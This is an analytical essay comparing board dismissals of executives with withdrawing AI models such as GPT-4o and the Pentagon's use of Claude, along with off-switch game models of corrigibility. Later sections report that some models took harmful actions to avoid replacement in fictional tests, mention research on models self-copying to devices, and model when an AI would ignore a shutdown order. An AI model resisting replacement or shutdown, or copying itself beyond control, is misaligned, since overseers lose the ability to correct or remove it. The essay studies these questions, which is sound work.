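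Every state bars people from revealing a former employer's trade secrets, even if they are free to compete (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009). They may also have signed a non-solicitation clause, a promise not to recruit former colleagues or approach customers. Washington will still allow these clauses for up to 18 months, according to the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer.

Executives also owe the company loyalty while in office. They can generally plan a new business, but they risk a lawsuit if they recruit colleagues for it or use the company's secrets. Most of that duty ends with the job, so a board that dismisses a leader for preparing a rival company may free the leader to build it openly.

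### Whether non-competes keep people in place

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905 and lifted the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, in a general reform of its antitrust law. Marx and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008). They followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan or in one of ten states that still did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer.

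After 1985, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became about 20% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was stronger for narrow specialists and for people whose work drew heavily on their own employer's patents. Such people are often the hardest for a company to replace.

Mobility in Michigan rose less than elsewhere, and California's technology boom may explain part of the gap. Patents also don't show whether an inventor quit or lost the job. Even if the result is accurate, about four in five of the expected moves still happened, so non-competes would reduce the risk of an exodus but not remove it.

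A non-compete can also make the leader harder to remove. Someone who earns $10 million a year and would have to sit out two years would lose $20 million more from a dismissal than someone who could start a similar job the next day, and so has more reason to fight it. Severance can make up the difference, which is one reason boards often combine the two.

### How well talent travels

A rival also has to judge whether the people it hires will do as well in their new jobs. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda studied star security analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Those who changed employers did worse immediately and were still doing worse five years later. The published version reports that the decline was largest for analysts who moved alone or to a weaker firm, and lasted only two years for those who moved between similar firms. Analysts who brought colleagues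 or joined a stronger firm had no significant decline.

Some decline in performance is expected because analysts become stars after unusually good years. That does not easily explain why those who moved with colleagues declined less. But banks willing to hire a whole team may have prepared better for its arrival, so the colleagues may not account for all of the difference.

If the result applies to executives, a dismissed leader is worth more to a rival if colleagues come too, and so has a strong reason to recruit them before leaving. The board may protect the company better by keeping the leader's closest colleagues than by restricting the leader. Apple lost only a handful of people to NeXT at first, but they included an engineer who had been designing Apple's next computer.

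### Infinity Ward, 2010

In March 2010 the video game publisher Activision fired Jason West and Vince Zampella, the heads of its California studio Infinity Ward. Four months earlier the studio had released *Modern Warfare 2*, a record-breaking game in the *Call of Duty* series.

According to their lawyer, Robert Schwartz, in *Respawn's West And Zampella Sound Off On Upcoming Activision Lawsuit* (McNamara, 2012), the two men had used their outside option to win a concession from Activision in 2008. Their contracts had less than seven months to run, and Activision wanted a sequel. Because it was merging with another company, it also had to state that no key employees planned to leave. It gave West and Zampella a veto over any new *Modern Warfare* game. Schwartz believed that Activision never meant to honour this promise, and that it started looking for grounds to fire them about a year before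 it did so. Each side accused the other of exploiting its dependence, a problem known as hold-up.

Activision argued that the pair had been disloyal. While still under contract, they had flown on a private jet to lunch with the chief executive of Electronic Arts, Activision's main rival. They replied that they had told him he could not hire them. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that about six weeks after the dismissal they had a new studio, Respawn, and a deal with Electronic Arts.

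Activision offered Infinity Ward's staff their outstanding bonuses and a 50% pay rise if they stayed to make the next game. At least 40 of about 100 employees still left, 38 of them for Respawn, according to PC Gamer. They included 18 of the 21 best-paid people at the studio, Kill Screen reported. Some said they left because Activision was withholding money they had already earned. Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model supports paying people extra to stay, but a delayed bonus is likely to make staff distrust their employer.

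West and Zampella sued for $36 million and creative control, Activision countersued, and 38 current and former employees sued for up to $125 million in bonuses. Activision paid the former developers $42 million in May 2012 and settled the remaining claims confidentially soon afterwards.

*Truce in Activision legal war with 'Call of Duty' makers* (2012) reports that the next game, *Modern Warfare 3*, took in $1 billion in its first 16 days. Activision could therefore lose most of its best-paid developers and still sell the series they had created. But it had to bring in another studio to help finish the game, and that studio put aside its own project. According to Zampella, Activision claimed that the game would have made it $700 million more with the old team, though Activision was seeking damages and so had an interest in a high estimate. Respawn did not release its first game until 2014,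 which suggests that a team's departure can hurt its old employer years before it does much to help the new one.

### Tesla's award to Elon Musk

Tesla's shareholders faced a threat of this kind even though nobody was trying to dismiss the chief executive, Elon Musk. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he was "uncomfortable growing Tesla to be a leader in AI & robotics" without about 25% of the votes, nearly double his stake, and that he would otherwise rather build products outside Tesla (Fortune, 2024). He already had somewhere to build them, because he had founded the AI company xAI the year before.

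Musk wanted some protection from dismissal. In July 2025 he told investors he feared activist shareholders could oust him, but said the board should still be able to fire him if he went "crazy", according to Fortune (2025).

That autumn the board asked shareholders to approve an award of up to 423.7 million shares over ten years. The full award would be worth nearly $1 trillion if Tesla's market value rose from about $1.4 trillion to $8.5 trillion and the company met its operating targets. Musk could vote the shares as he earned them but would have to stay at least seven and a half years to receive their financial value. In an interview reproduced in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), a regulatory filing, board chair Robyn Denholm said the directors would have given him the votes without the money if they could, but that a company can create shares with extra votes only before it lists.

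Denholm argued that Tesla might become just another car company without Musk. Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, the other member of the committee that designed the award, called him a "talent magnet" in a video transcribed by Tesla, because many people join the company to work with him. Denholm warned that he would probably leave or give Tesla less attention if shareholders voted against the award. But when an interviewer asked whether Tesla would be worth half as much without him, she said it was very hard to tell. Shareholders needed some estimate of how much value Tesla would lose without him to judge how much it was worth paying to keep him.

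Critics said that Musk was holding shareholders hostage and already owned enough of Tesla to want it to succeed. His 13% stake was worth about $180 billion, so he would have lost about $45 billion if his departure had cut Tesla's value by a quarter, while threatening to leave cost him nothing. On this view, shareholders should have refused his demand because he was unlikely to carry out the threat.

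However, Musk could have kept his job and shares while taking his best ideas to xAI. That threat is more believable than resignation because he would have lost much less by carrying it out. Doing so would also have raised the question of loyalty. Governance experts told BusinessLIVE (2024) that even his warning might conflict with his duties as chief executive.

If this was the real danger, the award dealt with it only indirectly. A group of investors, including several state treasurers, complained that the board had not limited Musk's outside commitments. Denholm answered that Musk could not meet the targets without focusing on Tesla. Critics also doubted that the directors could bargain hard with him. Denholm had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from her board work, and the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis (2025) counted only five of the nine directors as independent.

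Tesla shareholders approved Musk's pay award on 6 November 2025 with more than 75% of the vote, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's $1T Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval* (2025). It would have passed even without insiders' shares, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Tesla’s Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025). Outside investors evidently thought the award was worth its price, but because they approved it, nobody found out whether Musk would have left had they rejected it.

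The award could make a later dismissal much harder. The investor group calculated that Musk's voting power could reach 28.8%. If holders of 70% of the other shares voted, his opponents would need about 61% of those votes to defeat him with his voting power at 13%, and about 79% with it at 28.8%.

Six weeks after the vote, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the share options from Musk's 2018 award. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk was liable, according to *Current Month (December 2025)* (O'Connell, 2025), and did not decide whether the award had been fair to Tesla. Glass Lewis had already put Musk's stake at 19.8%, a figure that probably includes those options. If so, the ruling gave him more than half of the increase he had asked for in 2024, as payment for past work.

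Challenging the 2025 award in court will be harder. Tesla has moved its legal home to Texas, and under a bylaw its board adopted in May 2025, shareholders need at least 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf. A 3% stake was worth about $42 billion that October.

### Teams that move between AI laboratories

AI researchers can change employers more easily than most skilled workers, because many of the largest American laboratories are in California and use similar methods. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Two people who helped bring about Sam Altman's dismissal also later left to start companies. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with many former OpenAI colleagues. Her company raised about $2 billion that summer, before releasing a product.

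New laboratories can lose people just as easily. Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025. Two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026.

A large company can also hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology without buying the start-up. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for such a deal with Windsurf, which made a coding tool. Google hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a small part of the staff. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the remaining business within days. Nvidia made a similar agreement in December 2025 with the chip designer Groq, whose founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia.

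The licence lets the team continue its work without being accused of stealing trade secrets, and the fee can compensate investors. But the start-up must agree to the licence, so a dismissed leader cannot use such a deal against a board that refuses to sign. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 was unusually threatening because Microsoft already had rights to most of the technology. It also offered to take everyone, whereas employees who expect a deal like Windsurf's have reason to fear the leader will leave without them.

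Moving hundreds of people is much harder than moving twenty, because a group that large needs a lot of computing power from the start, and few companies have enough to spare. If a new laboratory rented 20,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, it would spend about $440 million a year before salaries. Investors may provide that much for a famous founder, but arranging it would probably take longer than a weekend.

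Unvested shares add to the cost of hiring a dismissed leader's staff. If 700 people would each give up $5 million by leaving, a new employer would have to pay $3.5 billion to cover their losses. This incentive to stay weakens as the shares vest, especially once employees can sell them.

Only a few very large companies could hire a leading laboratory's whole staff at short notice. Before dismissing a leader, a board could ask those companies whether they would do so, but asking would also alert them that the leader might soon be available.

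## Withdrawing AI systems that people depend on: cases so far

Withdrawing an AI model that people depend on can be difficult, even though a model, unlike a chief executive, cannot take a job with a rival or persuade colleagues to follow it. OpenAI had to bring back one model within days of removing it, and the Pentagon kept using another for months after ordering its removal. In the cases so far, all the resistance came from people, and none of the AI systems had a chief executive's broad authority to make decisions.

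### OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and each ChatGPT account lost the older models when it received the new one. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had allowed no transition period. The removed models included GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, upvoted by 10,000 people, in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

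The next day, Sam Altman agreed to let subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version, have GPT-4o back, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it again. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement of the model.

Some of the anger was about GPT-5 rather than the loss of GPT-4o. In another post that Willison reproduced, Altman explained that the feature that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers each question had been broken for much of the first day, which made the new model seem "way dumber". A new chief executive who had a disastrous first day would make the predecessor look better in the same way. The backlash is an unreliable measure of how attached people were to the old model.

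On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users had told the company that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to move creative work to a newer model. OpenAI said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly tone and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. TechRadar reported that users objected again, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 13 February as planned.

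| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, with a fault on its first day | GPT-5.2, with settings for tone and warmth |
| Who lost GPT-4o | Free and paying users | Paying users who still had it |
| Daily use beforehand | Not published | 0.1% of users |
| Result | Back for paying users within days | Retirement held |

The 0.1% figure may understate how many people wanted GPT-4o, because free users could no longer choose it. GPT-5 was available to more than 700 million people in August 2025, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025), and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. If one user in twenty was paying, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. That is still a small minority, which suggests that most people had needed time or a better replacement more than GPT-4o itself.

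The notice was probably not decisive, since two weeks is hardly "plenty". Paying users had also had almost six months to switch at their own pace, which seems more important. OpenAI could then see how many had not switched, whereas in August it had learned how people felt only by removing the model. But the few who remained may have been the most attached, and counting them does not measure how much each one lost.

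OpenAI also left GPT-4o available through its API, which lets programmers build a model into their own software, so users could still reach it with some technical work. People who switched to GPT-5.1 had to move again soon afterwards, because that model left ChatGPT too, on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### The Pentagon and Claude

In the US government's break with Anthropic, the customer wanted to stop using a model and the supplier objected. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the military to use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February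 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms, and it refused.

On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post quoted by ExecutiveGov. But Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), which suggests that the Pentagon still needed the technology for a time.

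Claude was by then part of the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that American forces were using to identify and rank targets in Iran. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, reported that the military would keep using Claude there until a replacement was ready.

On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, but they missed the 2 September deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported him saying that Maven had switched months earlier. If he is right, the system that soldiers relied on in combat switched before some of the other classified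 work did.

Finding another supplier took the Pentagon much less time than moving the work. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon now uses several models, and Michael conceded that relying on just one had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

It is less clear how much worse off the Pentagon is without Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But this official also complained that the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work did not allow AI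 agents or a link to email, and those restrictions could account for most of the difference.

A phase-out makes sense if losing the model suddenly would be worse than trusting its supplier for a few more months. Suppose a model does work worth $10 million a month, staff could do $4 million worth without it, and a replacement will take six months to install. Stopping at once would cost $36 million. The customer should stop at once only if it expects the supplier to cause more than $36 million in damage during those six months.

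The Pentagon called Anthropic a national security risk but kept Claude in a targeting system during a war. Officials may have thought that the risk of sabotage was small, or that they could not manage without the model.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic and the government disagree about who was exploiting whom. Hegseth said American forces would "never be held hostage" by a technology company's ideology. In his view, a supplier that could veto military uses of its model could exert pressure just when the military had no alternative. Anthropic says it asked for only two restrictions, and that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

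The government went beyond ending a contract and punished Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk", which stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Dario Amodei said in a statement reported by DW that contractors could still use Claude in other projects. Hegseth had wanted to stop them from doing any business with Anthropic.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says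 US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with hostile states and the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

Popular AI (2026) stressed in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that even the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The government's formal authority to drop the model was therefore as secure as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive, and the delay came from the work of replacing the model.

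On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse argued that they would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Other parts of the government have been less determined to drop Claude. According to Will (*Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026), in September Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer of Claude to federal agencies until the end of October.

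The government has also tried to protect itself from suppliers while it still depends on them. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a memo the president issued in June requires suppliers to get the government's permission before they switch off, weaken or alter a model that troops rely on. This reduces the risk that a supplier will cut off the military in a dispute, but it could also delay a developer that finds a dangerous fault and wants to withdraw the model quickly.

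### Bans and outages

A sudden loss of access to an AI system is a cleaner measure of dependence than a planned withdrawal, because users have no time to prepare. A chief executive's unexpected stay in hospital is a similar test of a company's dependence.

An early case occurred in Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. They used hourly records of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

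This design, called difference-in-differences, adjusts for events that affected programmers everywhere. Suppose programmers in Italy went from ten code changes a day to five, while those elsewhere went from ten to nine. The ban would then account for a fall of four rather than five.

Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. They also found a sharp rise in the use of tools to bypass internet restrictions. Many programmers may therefore have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by learning to work without it.

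The size of the fall is also uncertain. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first estimate is therefore weak evidence that programmers in general depended on ChatGPT in 2023.

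Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often, so researchers can average over many of them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially shares in companies that had just released news. Some investors evidently relied on it to interpret the news. But investors can often postpone a trade for a few hours without much harm, so the drop in trading does not show that anyone lost much.

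Both studies concern the early years of chatbots, when a programmer typically asked for a piece of code and checked it. Agents now carry out whole tasks, so losing them could do more damage. A better test may come from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models and developers in India lost them overnight, as Constantin recounts. Researchers could compare those developers' output with that of people who used other companies' models.

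### Growing reliance on AI

Anthropic's use of Claude shows how quickly reliance can grow. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an Infobae report on a securities filing. In a post that month about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work. The estimate is less certain than the code figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

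Neither figure measures indispensability, which depends on the best available replacement. A company whose code comes almost entirely from Claude might lose little if it could switch to a similar model in a week, but it would lose far more if every comparable model became unavailable at once. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they returned to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 2% of the present amount. The loss in useful work would probably be much smaller, because lines of code are a poor measure of value. However, the engineers would also have to maintain a large amount of code that they had reviewed rather than written.

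Managers sometimes create this reliance deliberately. One defence official told Vincent that staff must put every piece of work through an AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants them to learn a new skill, and they may well do so. But if nobody practises the old way of working, it becomes less useful as a fallback, and the share of work that involves AI is a poor measure of how much the fallback has weakened.

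### How laboratories retire models

OpenAI gives companies and universities more leeway than individuals when it retires a model. They can turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This is sensible if a business has built a model into procedures that many people use, because a sudden change disrupts the business much more than it does one person who has to get used to a new tone. But the policy does little for someone who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, and the August complaints came largely from individuals.

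Anthropic made a broader promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the company can use them to run the same model again. Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

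Anthropic stored the weights partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped that a less final form of retirement would give them less reason to. Another reason was that some users miss old models, but storing the weights does not help them unless Anthropic also pays for the computers to run those models. Keeping many old models in service is expensive, and OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o partly to concentrate on the models most people use.

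## What carries over from executives to an AI

A developer can store a retired AI model and later run it again exactly as it was, which no board can do with a chief executive. The record on dismissals is therefore only a partial guide to withdrawing an AI. The main things that protect a chief executive from dismissal all have counterparts for an AI, but some work quite differently.

| What protects a chief executive | Nearest counterpart for an AI | Main difference |
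|---|---|---|
| Staff loyalty | Users' attachment | Users can complain or cancel, but they don't do the company's work |
| Investor pressure | Customers' dependence | Customers lose a service at once, while investors react to what they expect |
| Lack of a ready successor | Lack of a working fallback | The operator can test a replacement on the same work beforehand |
| Control of the company seal | Control of credentials, hardware and model weights | Several organisations may each control a part |
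| A rival employer | Copies that run elsewhere | A copy can run elsewhere while the original stays where it is |

### How the mechanisms differ

OpenAI's employees could have stopped the company's work in 2023 by leaving, whereas people who missed GPT-4o could only complain or cancel their subscriptions. Users' decisions also depend less on one another. When an engineer resigns, colleagues' projects suffer and more colleagues have a reason to leave, but a cancelled subscription does not make ChatGPT worse for other users. User protests are therefore less likely to have a tipping point, which can make a staff revolt sudden.

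Customers' dependence is more like the pressure that boards face. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, lists reasons people may not take a system offline even when they see that they should. They may need the revenue, essential services may rely on the system, or powerful backers may object. They may also have staked their reputations on it, much as directors have on the chief executive they chose. But a hospital can measure its dependence by switching a system off for an hour on a quiet day, while a board can't test how investors would react to a dismissal without alarming them.

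An operator can also run a replacement model alongside the old one for months, which is a far better test than a deputy gets. But the two models may share a fault. If a hospital withdraws a model because it misreads a certain kind of scan, a replacement that was trained on the same scans may misread them too.

The company seal that Allen Wu kept at Arm China was a single object, but an AI agent may have dozens of passwords and may have started jobs that continue without it. Control may also be split among a customer who can cancel the agent's passwords, a cloud provider that can shut down the computers, and a developer that can stop offering the model. None of them can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded.

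If a copy of an AI runs elsewhere, the first operator still has the original, whereas a company loses a leader who joins a rival. The AI therefore can't use the copy to threaten to deprive anyone of its work, but the copy can keep running after the operator withdraws the original. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* links to experiments suggesting that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as smart ovens. The large models that businesses rely on need far more computing power, so they would be harder to hide.

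### The off-switch game

Most chief executives want to keep their jobs, but an AI need not. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would let a person switch it off. In their model, the AI is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the AI has only a rough idea of it and aims solely to do what is best for the human. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off. Switching it off is worth 0.

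A human who makes no mistakes allows the action only if U is above 0, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than the AI would achieve by acting or by switching itself off. The same is true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over all the values the AI thinks possible. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10, a 30% chance that it is −5 and a 10% chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 2.5 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action in both of the harmful cases.

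This result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The AI should wait only if the harm the human prevents outweighs the good the human blocks by mistake. In the numerical example, a human who catches every harmful action prevents an average loss of 3.5. If that human also blocked more than 58% of the good actions, the AI would do better to act without asking.

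*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact cut-off for when the AI's beliefs follow a bell curve. The AI should wait if the action's expected value is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), where σ measures the AI's uncertainty and β the human's tendency to err. Doubling the AI's uncertainty therefore makes this range four times as wide.

The AI may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has a program for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely. A suitable program is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. A program suited to the old system is worth −1 on the new one, and a program suited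 to the new system crashes the computer on the old one, which is worth −5.

If the AI always asks, the human agrees only on the new system, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. Even an AI with exactly the human's goals would therefore sometimes act without asking. But if it could tell the human which program it had, the human would always choose correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that complete communication lets the AI defer without loss, although limited communication can make it defer less.

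This resembles Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies that account to AI and suggests that an AI's incentive to share information may depend on what it believes the human knows.

### When stopping the AI is expensive

In the original game, a human who switches off the AI loses only the action it would have taken. As an illustration that does not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, suppose the human also loses D by losing the AI. The human now switches it off only when the action's value, U, is below −D. If D is 8, the human lets an action worth −5 go ahead.

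The AI still has every reason to wait for permission, but the human is less willing to block it. In the earlier example, waiting is now worth 3.7 on average instead of 6, because the human blocks only the action worth −20. If a fallback reduced D to 4, the human would also block the action worth −5, and the average would rise to 4.4.

Delay can make this problem worse. If an AI causes a loss of 5 every month, paying 8 once to remove it is worthwhile by the second month. But an operator who compares the cost of removal with only the coming month's loss will postpone removal every month.

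An operator who can refuse one action without shutting down the AI avoids most of this loss. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that this option also matters when the game has many rounds. In their example, an AI with 100 rounds ahead of it proposes an action worth −1, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI does better by ignoring the order and proposing a different action worth 1. The problem disappears if the human can also answer "wait", because the AI can then conclude from a shutdown order that it has nothing useful left to do.

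### Easier or harder to dismiss

The best argument that an AI is easier to dismiss than a person is that the operator can undo a mistake. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. A board that regrets dismissing a chief executive may find that the person has joined a competitor or wants better terms. An AI also cannot vote shares to replace the directors, claim severance under a contract, or sue.

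These advantages are real, but people and companies can supply much of what the AI lacks. For example, Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's treatment of Claude. Restoring a model also takes money, since Anthropic's costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. The possibility of a return can also encourage resistance, because users who know the old model still exists have a reason to keep asking for it.

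People who think an AI is harder to dismiss point to how much work it can do. If one model does the work of thousands of people, withdrawing it is like dismissing the chief executive and most of the staff on the same day. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human skills may decline even before an AI can replace them, because companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

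Lost skills can take years to rebuild. Suppose an AI does work that once took 5,000 specialists, and only 500 people can still do it. If each of them can train one newcomer a year, and the newcomers then do the same, there will be 4,000 specialists after three years and 8,000 after four. A company that had kept 2,500 specialists could get back to 5,000 in one year.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people lose skill when they rely on AI. In its equation, people who stop using AI relearn at a speed proportional to (H + 0.01)(1 − H), where H is their remaining skill on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone with half their skill left improves about 25 times as fast as someone with none. The paper also cites a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI to look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After 12 weeks, their detection rate without AI had fallen by about a fifth.

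Their more dramatic prediction, that skill collapses once AI is about 85% as capable as an expert, is much less certain. They estimated the speed of forgetting in each field from a single measurement. Their main test uses national mathematics scores and internet use, and many other things could explain why those scores fell.

Kulveit and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with whole societies, argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, even if they can still vote. This can happen without any AI seeking power. OpenAI's staff could force their board to back down in 2023 because the company needed them. If AI had been doing their work, the board could have ignored their letter.

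*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a bargaining model, in which the gains from trade with people fall to zero as AI stops depending on them. Both arguments describe a possible future rather than something anyone has observed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Competition between developers also makes it easier to drop any one model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but an organisation that switches models still depends on AI.

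A third view is that the answer depends on whether developers build the AI to accept correction. An AI built that way could hand over its passwords, brief its replacement and report its own faults more willingly than most dismissed leaders would. Otherwise, it could use the same access to make itself harder to remove. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes tests in fictional scenarios where some models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions.

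The off-switch game supports this third view, since it shows how uncertainty can give an AI a reason to accept correction. But an AI that is too unsure of what people want is not much use. The result also depends on the developer giving the AI the right beliefs. *New paper*, an announcement from the AI safety institute MIRI, summarises a reply by Carey, who wanted AI systems to obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions. For instance, it might be enough for one small, verified component to work correctly.

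AIs that would each wait for approval on their own may not do so as a group. Agrawal and colleagues show that two such AIs will still wait if the combined effect of their actions is the sum of the separate effects, but may not if the actions interact. This is a serious limitation for companies that run large teams of agents.

Willingness to accept correction will probably matter more as AI systems become more capable, but it does not reduce the cost D. A hospital would struggle to withdraw even a perfectly cooperative AI if nobody else could run its pharmacy. So far, people's dependence on AI systems, rather than resistance by the systems, has delayed withdrawals.

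### Conditions for a credible right to revoke

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recommends that organisations that depend on an AI keep independent fallbacks, retain expertise and test transitions. The cases of executives and AI models suggest more specific conditions, all of which involve trade-offs.

The operator needs a fallback that does not depend on the same supplier, and should test it by occasionally switching the AI off. The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Claude after relying on a single model. If a sudden withdrawal would cause $50 million of damage without a fallback and $10 million with one, a fallback that costs $2 million a year is worth buying when the chance of needing it is at least 5% a year.

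Some people must also keep doing the work themselves. Anthropic's engineers, for example, would struggle to maintain code that Claude wrote if they had lost the habit of writing their own. In Park and colleagues' model, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human skill. But if AI makes each task five times as fast, doing 20% by hand increases the total time by 80%, so it makes sense to limit this practice to skills people would need in an emergency. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses the term "governable dependence" for reliance on AI that preserves the abilities people need for their particular roles.

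People also need a reason to maintain their knowledge. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that an organisation may do better to let a person decide even when the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, because the person then has more reason to study the options. In return, the organisation accepts that some decisions will be worse.

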